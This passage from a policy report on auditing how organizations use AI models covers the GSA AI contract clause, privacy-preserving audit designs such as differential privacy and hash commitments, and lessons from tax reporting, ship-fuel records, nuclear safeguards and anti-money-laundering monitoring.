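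The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* notes that the final clause also excludes "technical system-level generated information" from the model's protected outputs. An hourly token count is technical information that may also reveal a workload, so contractors and agencies could still disagree about whether it is protected. *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that Tillipman welcomed the definition but thought much work remained.

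Protecting usage records can make an audit harder. The March draft let contractors use government data only to perform or support the contract, or for purposes the contracting officer had authorized in writing. It also required them to delete the data when the contract ended. Under these rules, a seller would need the agency's permission to show revealing usage counts to an outside auditor, and an auditor who arrived after the contract ended might find only the agency's copy.

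*GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 GSA announced a 40% discount for agencies on Claude usage priced by the token, with no minimum purchase. The agencies' bills will therefore depend on how many tokens they use, so the government's payment records should at least preserve totals.

The March draft would also have given auditors new records by requiring contractors to disclose, within 30 days of the award, every AI system they used to perform the contract. Systems that chose between models automatically would have had to record each choice and the reason for it. Those records would have filled the gap left by customers who don't log the answers from Microsoft's model router.

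The final clause is narrower and applies only when the government is buying AI, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. It normally exempts tools that a contractor uses internally and doesn't deliver to the government or let it access. Under this clause, a consultancy could draft a federal report with Claude on its own systems and deliver it without having to tell the agency. Companies therefore don't have to report every AI office assistant they use, but a ban on Chinese models in contract work would need a separate reporting rule.

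GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its existing regulations, so contracting officers could use it immediately, before it became mandatory on October 19. A formal rulemaking with public comment is still to come.

### Audits that disclose less

Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or control the use of AI models and found that commercial technology already exists for 15 of them. The legal rules are less developed. Monitoring individual queries affects privacy far more directly than monitoring a training run, but several designs could limit what an audit exposes.

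| Design | What the outsider learns | Status for AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Which customers exceed a limit | The EU has one for training, none for ordinary use |
| Aggregate | The total for a group | Exists in surveys and payment indexes |
| Staged disclosure | A pattern first, a name only if necessary | Police have used it for phone data |
| Yes-or-no auditor | The answer to one agreed question | Mostly a proposal |
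| Cryptographic commitment | Selected entries, with proof that nobody changed them | A proposal, though other software uses the technique |

Thresholds, like the heavy-user limit in compute provisioning audits, protect small users completely but would also leave out the housing office.

Aggregates protect individual customers only if nobody can work backward from them. If the city publishes a total for ten departments and nine of them publish their own figures, anyone can calculate the tenth. A method called differential privacy, which the Census Bureau used for the 2020 census, prevents this by adding random noise:

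typical noise = largest change that one customer could make / ε

A smaller ε gives more protection. With ε = 1, any published result is at most about 2.7 times as likely with one customer's data as without it. If one customer can add up to 200 million tokens, the typical noise is also 200 million tokens. That is only 0.1% of a 200-billion-token total for thousands of customers, but it would make the housing office's March figure of 300 million tokens nearly useless. Aggregates with this much protection can show trends but can't be used to check one organization's claims.

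Disclosing records in stages can identify one organization without exposing all the others at once. In *Chatrie*, Google first gave police an hour of anonymous location data for 19 phones near a robbery. It then gave them two hours of data for nine phones, and finally the names of three users. An AI seller could similarly start by reporting how many accounts had used a model heavily, and name a customer only at the end. The Supreme Court left open whether the procedure in *Chatrie* was lawful. Two justices thought it wasn't, partly because officers could demand more data at each stage without returning to a judge.

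An accredited auditor could see the full records and publish only a yes-or-no answer, though no system exists for accrediting such auditors. The law firm that reviewed Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli defense ministry played a related role. It examined business records that the public couldn't see, but Microsoft chose the firm and published more than a yes-or-no answer.

Even yes-or-no answers reveal a lot if outsiders can keep asking questions. Someone could narrow a figure between zero and one billion tokens to within a million in ten questions, by asking whether usage was above 500 million, then above 250 million or 750 million depending on the answer, and so on. The parties should therefore agree on the questions in advance. They could also record what the auditor opens. The March draft of the GSA clause would similarly have required sellers' staff to log and justify any access to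 government data.

A cryptographic commitment lets a seller fix its records now and reveal a few of them later:

1. Each day, the seller combines every usage entry with a secret random number and calculates a hash of the result.
2. It hashes these hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until only one hash remains. It sends that hash to the auditor.
3. If the auditor later asks about an entry, the seller reveals the entry, its random number and the neighboring hashes on the path to the final one. For a million entries, this takes about 20 hashes.
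4. The auditor repeats the calculation and checks that it gives the hash received earlier.

If the seller had changed the entry, the hashes wouldn't match. The random number stops an outsider from trying every plausible token count until one matches the hash. Web browsers already rely on a similar structure to check public logs of security certificates. With more advanced cryptography, a seller could also prove that the committed counts total less than a limit without revealing any of them. But a commitment can't prove that an entry was true when the seller first wrote it, or that the seller included every account.

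### How far access should go

The case for wider access is strongest for records of public bodies' AI use. These bodies' inventories have missed AI that affects the public, and the people affected seldom have another way to find out. Sellers already keep most of the necessary counts for billing, so access would mainly require a legal right and someone to check the figures.

A collection of usage records from many organizations would be valuable to spies, competitors and stock traders. Special rules for government customers also cost money, and Tillipman warns that sellers may need separate systems and new commitments from their suppliers. Officials may also ask for more than they need. In *Chatrie*, investigators wanted further data on all 19 phones and settled for nine only because Google insisted. A smaller AI seller, or one that depended on government contracts, might not resist such a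 request.

Much of this disagreement is about how detailed and how recent the records should be. Monthly totals by model are enough for an auditor who wants to know which model an office used and roughly how much, without prompts or hourly counts. Delaying the totals by several months would make them much less useful to a trader or an adversary. Private companies have a better claim to keep even these totals from the public, though they could show them to an auditor whom a client or regulator trusts. Checking a claim about why a model was used usually means reading what people typed, so it seems reasonable to require a specific suspicion and approval from someone other than the investigator.

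The city could publish the housing office's March totals by model in June, which would correct the office's statement about Alder without exposing any tenant. An inspector would need another reason to open the request log, such as a complaint from a rejected applicant.

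## How well have record-based audits worked in other fields?

If sellers gave auditors monthly totals by model, an auditor could compare those totals with an organization's own statement, as a tax office compares a worker's return with the employer's report. Tax offices, port inspectors, nuclear inspectors and banks have made this kind of comparison for decades. Some of these systems achieve almost complete compliance, while others produce millions of reports that nobody follows up.

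### Tax returns and employers' reports

In many countries, employers tell the tax office what they paid each worker, and banks tell it how much interest they paid each customer. The tax office matches these reports to tax returns by taxpayer number. If a worker leaves $5,000 of wages off a return, a computer can find the difference without anyone examining the worker's own papers. The employer has little reason to help hide the money, because it deducts wages from its taxable profit.

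*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) measured how well record-based audits work in an experiment with more than 40,000 taxpayers in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. Some letters said that an audit was certain, and others said that half of the recipients would be audited.

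The auditors found that people had failed to report about 0.3% of the income that third parties also reported, but around 40% of the income that nobody else reported. Since third parties reported about 95% of all income, the overall rate of evasion was low:

0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 40% ≈ 2.3%

Earlier audits and threatening letters led people to declare more self-reported income, but did not change how much they declared of the income that third parties reported. Danish workers may be no more honest about wages than about other income, but they could hide almost none of their wages because employers reported them. The experiment randomized audits and letters, not employers' reports, so the gap between the underreporting rates of 0.3% and 40% could partly reflect other differences between the two kinds of income. The auditors probably also missed some cash payments, in which case the 40% is too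 low.

US figures show a similar pattern. The US tax authority, the IRS, estimates the share of income that people misreport:

| Records that the tax office receives | Share misreported |
|---|---|
| Substantial third-party reports, and the payer withholds tax | 1% |
| Substantial third-party reports, no withholding | 6% |
| Few or no third-party reports | 55% |

Employers withhold tax from wages before paying workers, which could by itself explain the low rate for wages. The 6% is therefore the better measure of what reports achieve alone, though it is imperfect because sole proprietors, who make up much of the last row, can also overstate their expenses.

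The IRS projects that individuals failed to pay $381 billion in 2022 taxes because they underreported income. Income with little or no third-party reporting accounts for $179 billion of that, according to CRFB's *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*. These projections rest partly on audits of returns for 2014 to 2016. The IRS was due to update them in the fall of 2025 but has delayed the update, Johnson explains in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. Johnson, who started a research program at the agency, has also asked it to better measure what audits miss.

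Matching can also move the cheating to another line of the return. In Ecuador, the tax authority told firms that third-party records showed more revenue than they had declared. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, found that the firms declared more revenue but also raised their declared costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue. The authority had third-party records of sales but not of most costs, so it collected little more tax.

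AI bought by the token resembles wages. The housing office's seller counts the same tokens the office should be reporting and has no obvious reason to understate its sales. But employers must report wages to the tax office every year, while no general law requires AI sellers to report each customer's usage. Staff accounts and downloaded models are closer to cash income. If auditors matched only sellers' records, an organization that wanted to hide its AI use could switch to running Cedar on its own machines, as the Ecuadorian firms moved their adjustments to costs.

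Wage reporting works even though a country can have millions of employers. The employers all use a standard form and one taxpayer number for each worker. AI sellers have no such common number for their customers.

### Ship fuel and delivery notes

Ships burn most of their fuel far from any inspector. MARPOL, the international convention on pollution from ships, has limited the sulphur in their fuel to 0.50% since January 2020, down from 3.50%. The limit is 0.10% in emission control areas, which include the North Sea and the Baltic. Ships with scrubbers, which wash sulphur out of the exhaust, may burn fuel with more sulphur.

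When a ship takes on fuel (bunkering), the supplier fills in a bunker delivery note with details such as the quantity and sulphur content. IBIA (2023), an association for the bunker industry, quotes the rule that the ship must keep the note for three years. The supplier also provides a fuel sample. AMSA's *Implementation of the 1 January 2020 low sulphur fuel requirements* (2019), a notice from Australia's maritime regulator, explains that the supplier and a ship's officer must both sign the sealed sample, which stays on board for at least 12 months. A laboratory can later test the sample to check whether the note was accurate.

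Port inspectors look for inconsistencies between a ship's fuel delivery note and its other documents, and between its voyage plan and the compliant fuel on board (Steamship Mutual's *How will compliance with MARPOL Annex VI be determined?*). Suppose a ship burned 40 tonnes a day for ten days in the North Sea, so it needed 400 tonnes of low-sulphur fuel. If it entered with 50 tonnes and its delivery notes show only 250 more, at least 100 tonnes of the fuel it burned came from elsewhere. An auditor can test an AI reseller the same way, by comparing the tokens it sold with the tokens it bought.

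Since March 2020, ships without scrubbers have also been barred from carrying fuel with more than 0.50% sulfur for their own use. An inspector who finds such fuel in the tanks doesn't have to prove that the ship burned it. A ban on a Chinese model could likewise forbid contractors to keep its files on machines used for federal work. A copy on the disk would then be a violation even if no one had run it, though a contractor could still delete it before an inspection.

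Inspectors can also check ships at sea, using aircraft, drones and fixed stations to measure sulphur dioxide and carbon dioxide in the exhaust. The carbon dioxide indicates how much fuel the engine is burning, so the ratio of the two gases gives the fuel's sulphur content. Most of the results below come from the *European Maritime Transport Environmental Report 2025*, by the EU's maritime safety agency, EMSA. The Belgian figure is from the Institute of Natural Sciences' *North Sea aerial surveillance in 2025*.

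| Measurements | Limit | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| EMSA drones | 0.10% | 17% in 2021, 11% in 2022 and 2023 |
| EMSA drones | 0.50% | 8% in 2021, under 4% in 2022 |
| Belgian aircraft | 0.10% | 23 of 731 ships (3%) in 2025 |
| German fixed stations | 0.10% | 0.11% to 0.19% a year, 2021 to 2023 |

Most ships therefore appear to comply, but it's hard to say how much of this is due to delivery notes, since inspectors, fines and exhaust readings were all introduced as part of the same effort. Measured compliance also depends on where the instruments are. The German stations are in or near ports, where an inspector may soon board the ship. EMSA's drones mostly measured ships entering an emission control area. Within 500 kilometers of its border, 11–15% of readings were too high, compared with less than 5% farther away. Some crews may be switching to the cleaner, more expensive fuel too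 late, although EMSA cautions that its data can't establish this statistically.

The fuel that ships buy is seldom the problem. Ship & Bunker's *VPS 2025 Marine Fuel Review* reports that VPS, a fuel-testing company, found more than 0.53% sulphur in only 0.5% of its very-low-sulphur samples, though buyers who pay for tests may choose better suppliers than others do. Still, an auditor who read only the purchase records would see better compliance than one who measured exhaust. Scrubbers widen this gap, because a ship that has one can legally buy high-sulphur fuel and then switch the scrubber off. EMSA used drones to check 479 ships with scrubbers and found 47 over the limit, though some of the scrubbers may have been broken.

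The samples have weaknesses too. International guidelines recommend, but don't require, that suppliers take them where the fuel enters the receiving ship, drawing them continuously during the delivery with both sides watching. In a survey from February 2023 to January 2024, shipowners reported 354 unsatisfactory cases, and in more than 90% of the reported inconsistencies the supplier had not taken the sample at the ship. ICS, INTERTANKO and INTERCARGO's *Experiences gained from the implementation of the guidelines for the sampling* (2025) adds that some crews received a few bottles after the delivery, without learning where the contents came from. The survey asked only for bad cases, so it can't show how common they are. The three groups want the guidelines made mandatory or suppliers licensed, and they represent shipowners, who may face penalties for fuel that a supplier misdescribed.

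A ship has to check both the fuel delivery note and the fuel sample, according to *Fuel oil availability and quality*, a page by the IMO, the UN's shipping agency. An AI customer receives the equivalent of the note but usually not of the sample. The closest substitute is a set of stored prompts, answers and random seeds, which an auditor can test against an open-weight model. As with fuel, the auditor would learn little from the test if the seller chose the sample after finding out about the audit.

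Ships that avoid European ports also avoid most of these inspections. The Institute of Natural Sciences' *Air pollution by Russian shadow fleet in the North Sea* reports measurements that a Belgian aircraft took of ships between 2015 and 2025. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, ships that were under sanctions, sailed under the Russian flag or traded with Russian ports complied about as well as others. Afterward, 14.8% of them exceeded the limits, compared with 0.7% of other ships. In 2025, they made up about 5% of the ships measured but accounted for nearly 30% of the violations. Many of them pass through European waters without stopping, so an aircraft may detect a violation that no port inspector can follow up.

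An organization running Cedar on its own machines is in a similar position because it never has to go back to a seller. Power readings, the nearest equivalent of the exhaust plume, don't show which model is running.

### Nuclear material accounting

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement has to declare all its nuclear material, and its facilities keep accounts of it in four main steps:

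1. The operator divides each facility into areas and measures whatever enters or leaves them.
2. When material moves between facilities, the sender and the receiver both record the amount, and the state reports the transfers to the IAEA.
3. At least once a year in most facilities, the operator stops to count, weigh and analyze the stock.
4. IAEA inspectors compare the accounts with the reports and measure a sample of the stock themselves. They use seals and cameras to detect movements between visits.

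The difference between the books and the physical stock is called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kilograms of plutonium, adds 1,000, ships 950 and finds 244 at the end. The material unaccounted for (MUF) is 200 + 1,000 − 950 − 244 = 6 kilograms. A gap like this can arise without theft, because material sticks to pipes and goes into waste, and every measurement has an error. But inspectors can count sealed items such as fuel rods one by one, so a single missing rod needs an explanation.

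Measurement error limits how small a loss inspectors can detect from the accounts. If the standard error of this plant's annual balance is 1% of the 1,000 kilograms it handled, that is 10 kilograms. For inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting a loss, while raising a false alarm in only 5% of years when nothing is missing, the loss would have to be about 3.3 standard errors, or 33 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough that someone might be able to make a bomb, so large plants also depend on seals, cameras and more frequent checks.

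In January 2003, Japanese officials said that the accounts of the Tokai reprocessing plant were 206 kilograms of plutonium short, about 3% of the plutonium the plant had separated since 1977. They later recalculated the losses and reduced the figure to 59 kilograms. Nobody showed that any plutonium had left the site, but the accounts alone couldn't rule it out.

A more serious weakness is that records can omit a secret program, as they did in Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material and found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium for weapons, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha, where the inspectors worked. The inspectors normally had access only to agreed points in declared facilities. Measuring the declared material more accurately would not have exposed the program, because it was missing from the accounts.

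After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers in Iraq, and they uncovered the program. In 1997, the IAEA's board approved a model for an additional protocol that other states could sign. States that sign must also declare activities such as uranium mining, research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material. More than 140 states have brought such a protocol into force.

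Physical samples revealed that North Korea's 1992 plutonium declaration was incomplete. The country said it had separated about 90 grams in a single operation in 1990, but the IAEA's analysis of the samples indicated several operations. The agency demanded access to two more sites, and North Korea refused despite this evidence.

The IAEA limits what it concludes from a successful audit. In recent years, it has concluded for only a little over 70 states that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. These states have an additional protocol, and the agency has finished looking for signs of undeclared activities there. For most other states with comprehensive agreements, it concludes only that the declared material remained in peaceful use. Similarly, an AI auditor who successfully reconciles the records could conclude only that they match the declared use.

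The comparison with AI models is limited because copying Cedar's weights doesn't reduce the owner's stock, whereas removing a kilogram of plutonium from a plant leaves the plant with a kilogram less. An auditor could count every known copy in the city and be wrong a day later. Tokens are easier to count than plutonium because software can count them without measurement error, but they measure a flow of work and leave no stock to check afterward.

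The accounting method would suit AI chips much better. Chips have serial numbers, so an inspector can count them like fuel rods and check for missing ones. Avellar and Grunewald rate checks of export documents as low in effectiveness because smugglers can forge papers or hide behind complicated company structures. They point out that on-site inspectors also need a reliable record of which chips should be there. A complete count would show whether any declared chip was missing, but it wouldn't reveal a second, undeclared building.

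### Banks and suspicious transactions

Banks have to look for crime among their customers. They verify a new customer's identity, find out who owns a corporate customer, and monitor payments for unusual patterns. When software flags a payment, an employee reviews it and decides whether to send the authorities a suspicious-activity report. US banks must also report cash transactions above $10,000, whether or not they look suspicious.

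Under this system, the US Treasury's financial intelligence unit, FinCEN, received about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports and 20.8 million reports of large cash transactions in fiscal year 2023. Only a small fraction of reports seems to lead to any follow-up. *Getting to Effectiveness* (Bank Policy Institute, 2018) surveyed 19 US financial institutions, which had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious-activity reports in 2017. At the institutions that kept track, police or other investigators followed up on a median of 4% of reports. If that rate applied to all 19, about one alert in 625 led to a follow-up.

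The institute represents large banks, which would like to file fewer reports. Its 4% also understates use, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. Europol, the EU's police agency, reported in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) that European authorities investigated only about 10% of suspicious-transaction reports further. Neither percentage measures how much crime the system deters, because criminals who never open an account for fear of questions don't appear in either one.

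The 19 institutions employed more than 14,000 people on this work and spent about $2.4 billion a year. That is $3,750 per suspicious-activity report, although the money also paid for identity checks and screening against sanctions lists. Small banks spend more on compliance relative to their size. GAO's 2020 review of 11 US banks found that compliance cost about 2% of operating expenses at the three smallest and less than 1% at the three largest.

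Banks file so many reports partly because they can face large fines for missing a suspicious payment but seldom get into trouble for reporting an innocent one. AI sellers would probably behave the same way if they could be fined for failing to report "suspicious" use. A landlord's request to summarize a tenant's complaint might be routine or part of unlawful discrimination, and a seller would find it safer to report all such requests. Innocent customers would lose privacy, and investigators would have more irrelevant reports to set aside.

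A bank can also fail to monitor most of its transactions. TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties. Prosecutors said it had left 92% of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, out of its automated monitoring between January 2018 and April 2024. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. The bank had records of these payments but didn't examine them properly, partly because it was trying to limit costs.

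At Danske Bank's branch in Estonia, about €200 billion passed through the accounts of foreign customers between 2007 and 2015, and much of it was suspicious. An employee warned managers in 2013, but the business continued for about two more years. The bank made money from the customers it was supposed to watch. AI sellers would have the same conflict of interest, so an outside body would have to test any monitoring they do.

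Banks can measure the amount of a payment exactly, but they have to detect its criminal origin or purpose, which the amount doesn't show. Tax offices have an easier task because they want to know the amount itself. Similarly, an AI audit of how many Birch tokens the housing office used could work like wage reporting, while an audit of whether it used them to rank tenants unlawfully would be more like looking for money laundering. Sharing information between providers, as some banks do, would help with customers who split their purchases but wouldn't reveal what the purchases were for.

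### Which conditions hold for AI use

The tax results suggest that an independent second record matters most. Inspecting every worker's wages would be far too expensive, and the Danish audits found almost nothing to correct where employers had already reported. But the second record has to come from someone who can be held responsible for it. Employers face penalties for failing to report wages, and a port authority can detain a ship with missing papers. AI sellers may be liable for false invoices, but they generally don't face penalties for withholding usage records from an auditor.

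Lawmakers could close that gap for models bought by the token by requiring sellers to give large customers or public bodies an annual statement, similar to a wage statement, of the tokens they bought for each model. Sellers would put a common identifier for the customer on each statement and send a copy to an auditor. The requirement would have to cover resellers as well as developers, or many final customers would be left out.

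Downloaded models have no seller on whom lawmakers could place this duty. Heavier penalties might make an organization more careful about what it declares, but they wouldn't create a record of a copied file. Inspectors would have to examine disks and chips, as nuclear inspectors examine equipment and dust.

| Condition | Wages | Ship fuel | Nuclear material | Banking | AI bought by the token | Downloaded model |
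|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent second record | Employer's report | Supplier's copy of the delivery note | Sender's and receiver's reports | Other bank's records, seldom compared | Seller's usage record | Rental bill at most, without the model |
| Countable quantity | Money | Tonnes, sulphur content | Kilograms or items | Money, but not its origin | Tokens | Accelerator-hours, but not copies |
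| Few suppliers | No, but workers have one taxpayer number | No | Yes, for most material | No | Few leading developers, many resellers | No, anyone can pass on a copy |
| Penalties | For employers and workers | Fines, detained ships | Referral to the UN Security Council | Large fines for banks | For fraud, but no general duty to report use | For fraud, but no general duty to report use |
| Physical checks | Seldom needed | Fuel samples, exhaust readings | Stock counts, seals, surface samples | Of little help with purpose | Fingerprint questions while the service runs | Disk and chip inspections, if the auditor gets in |
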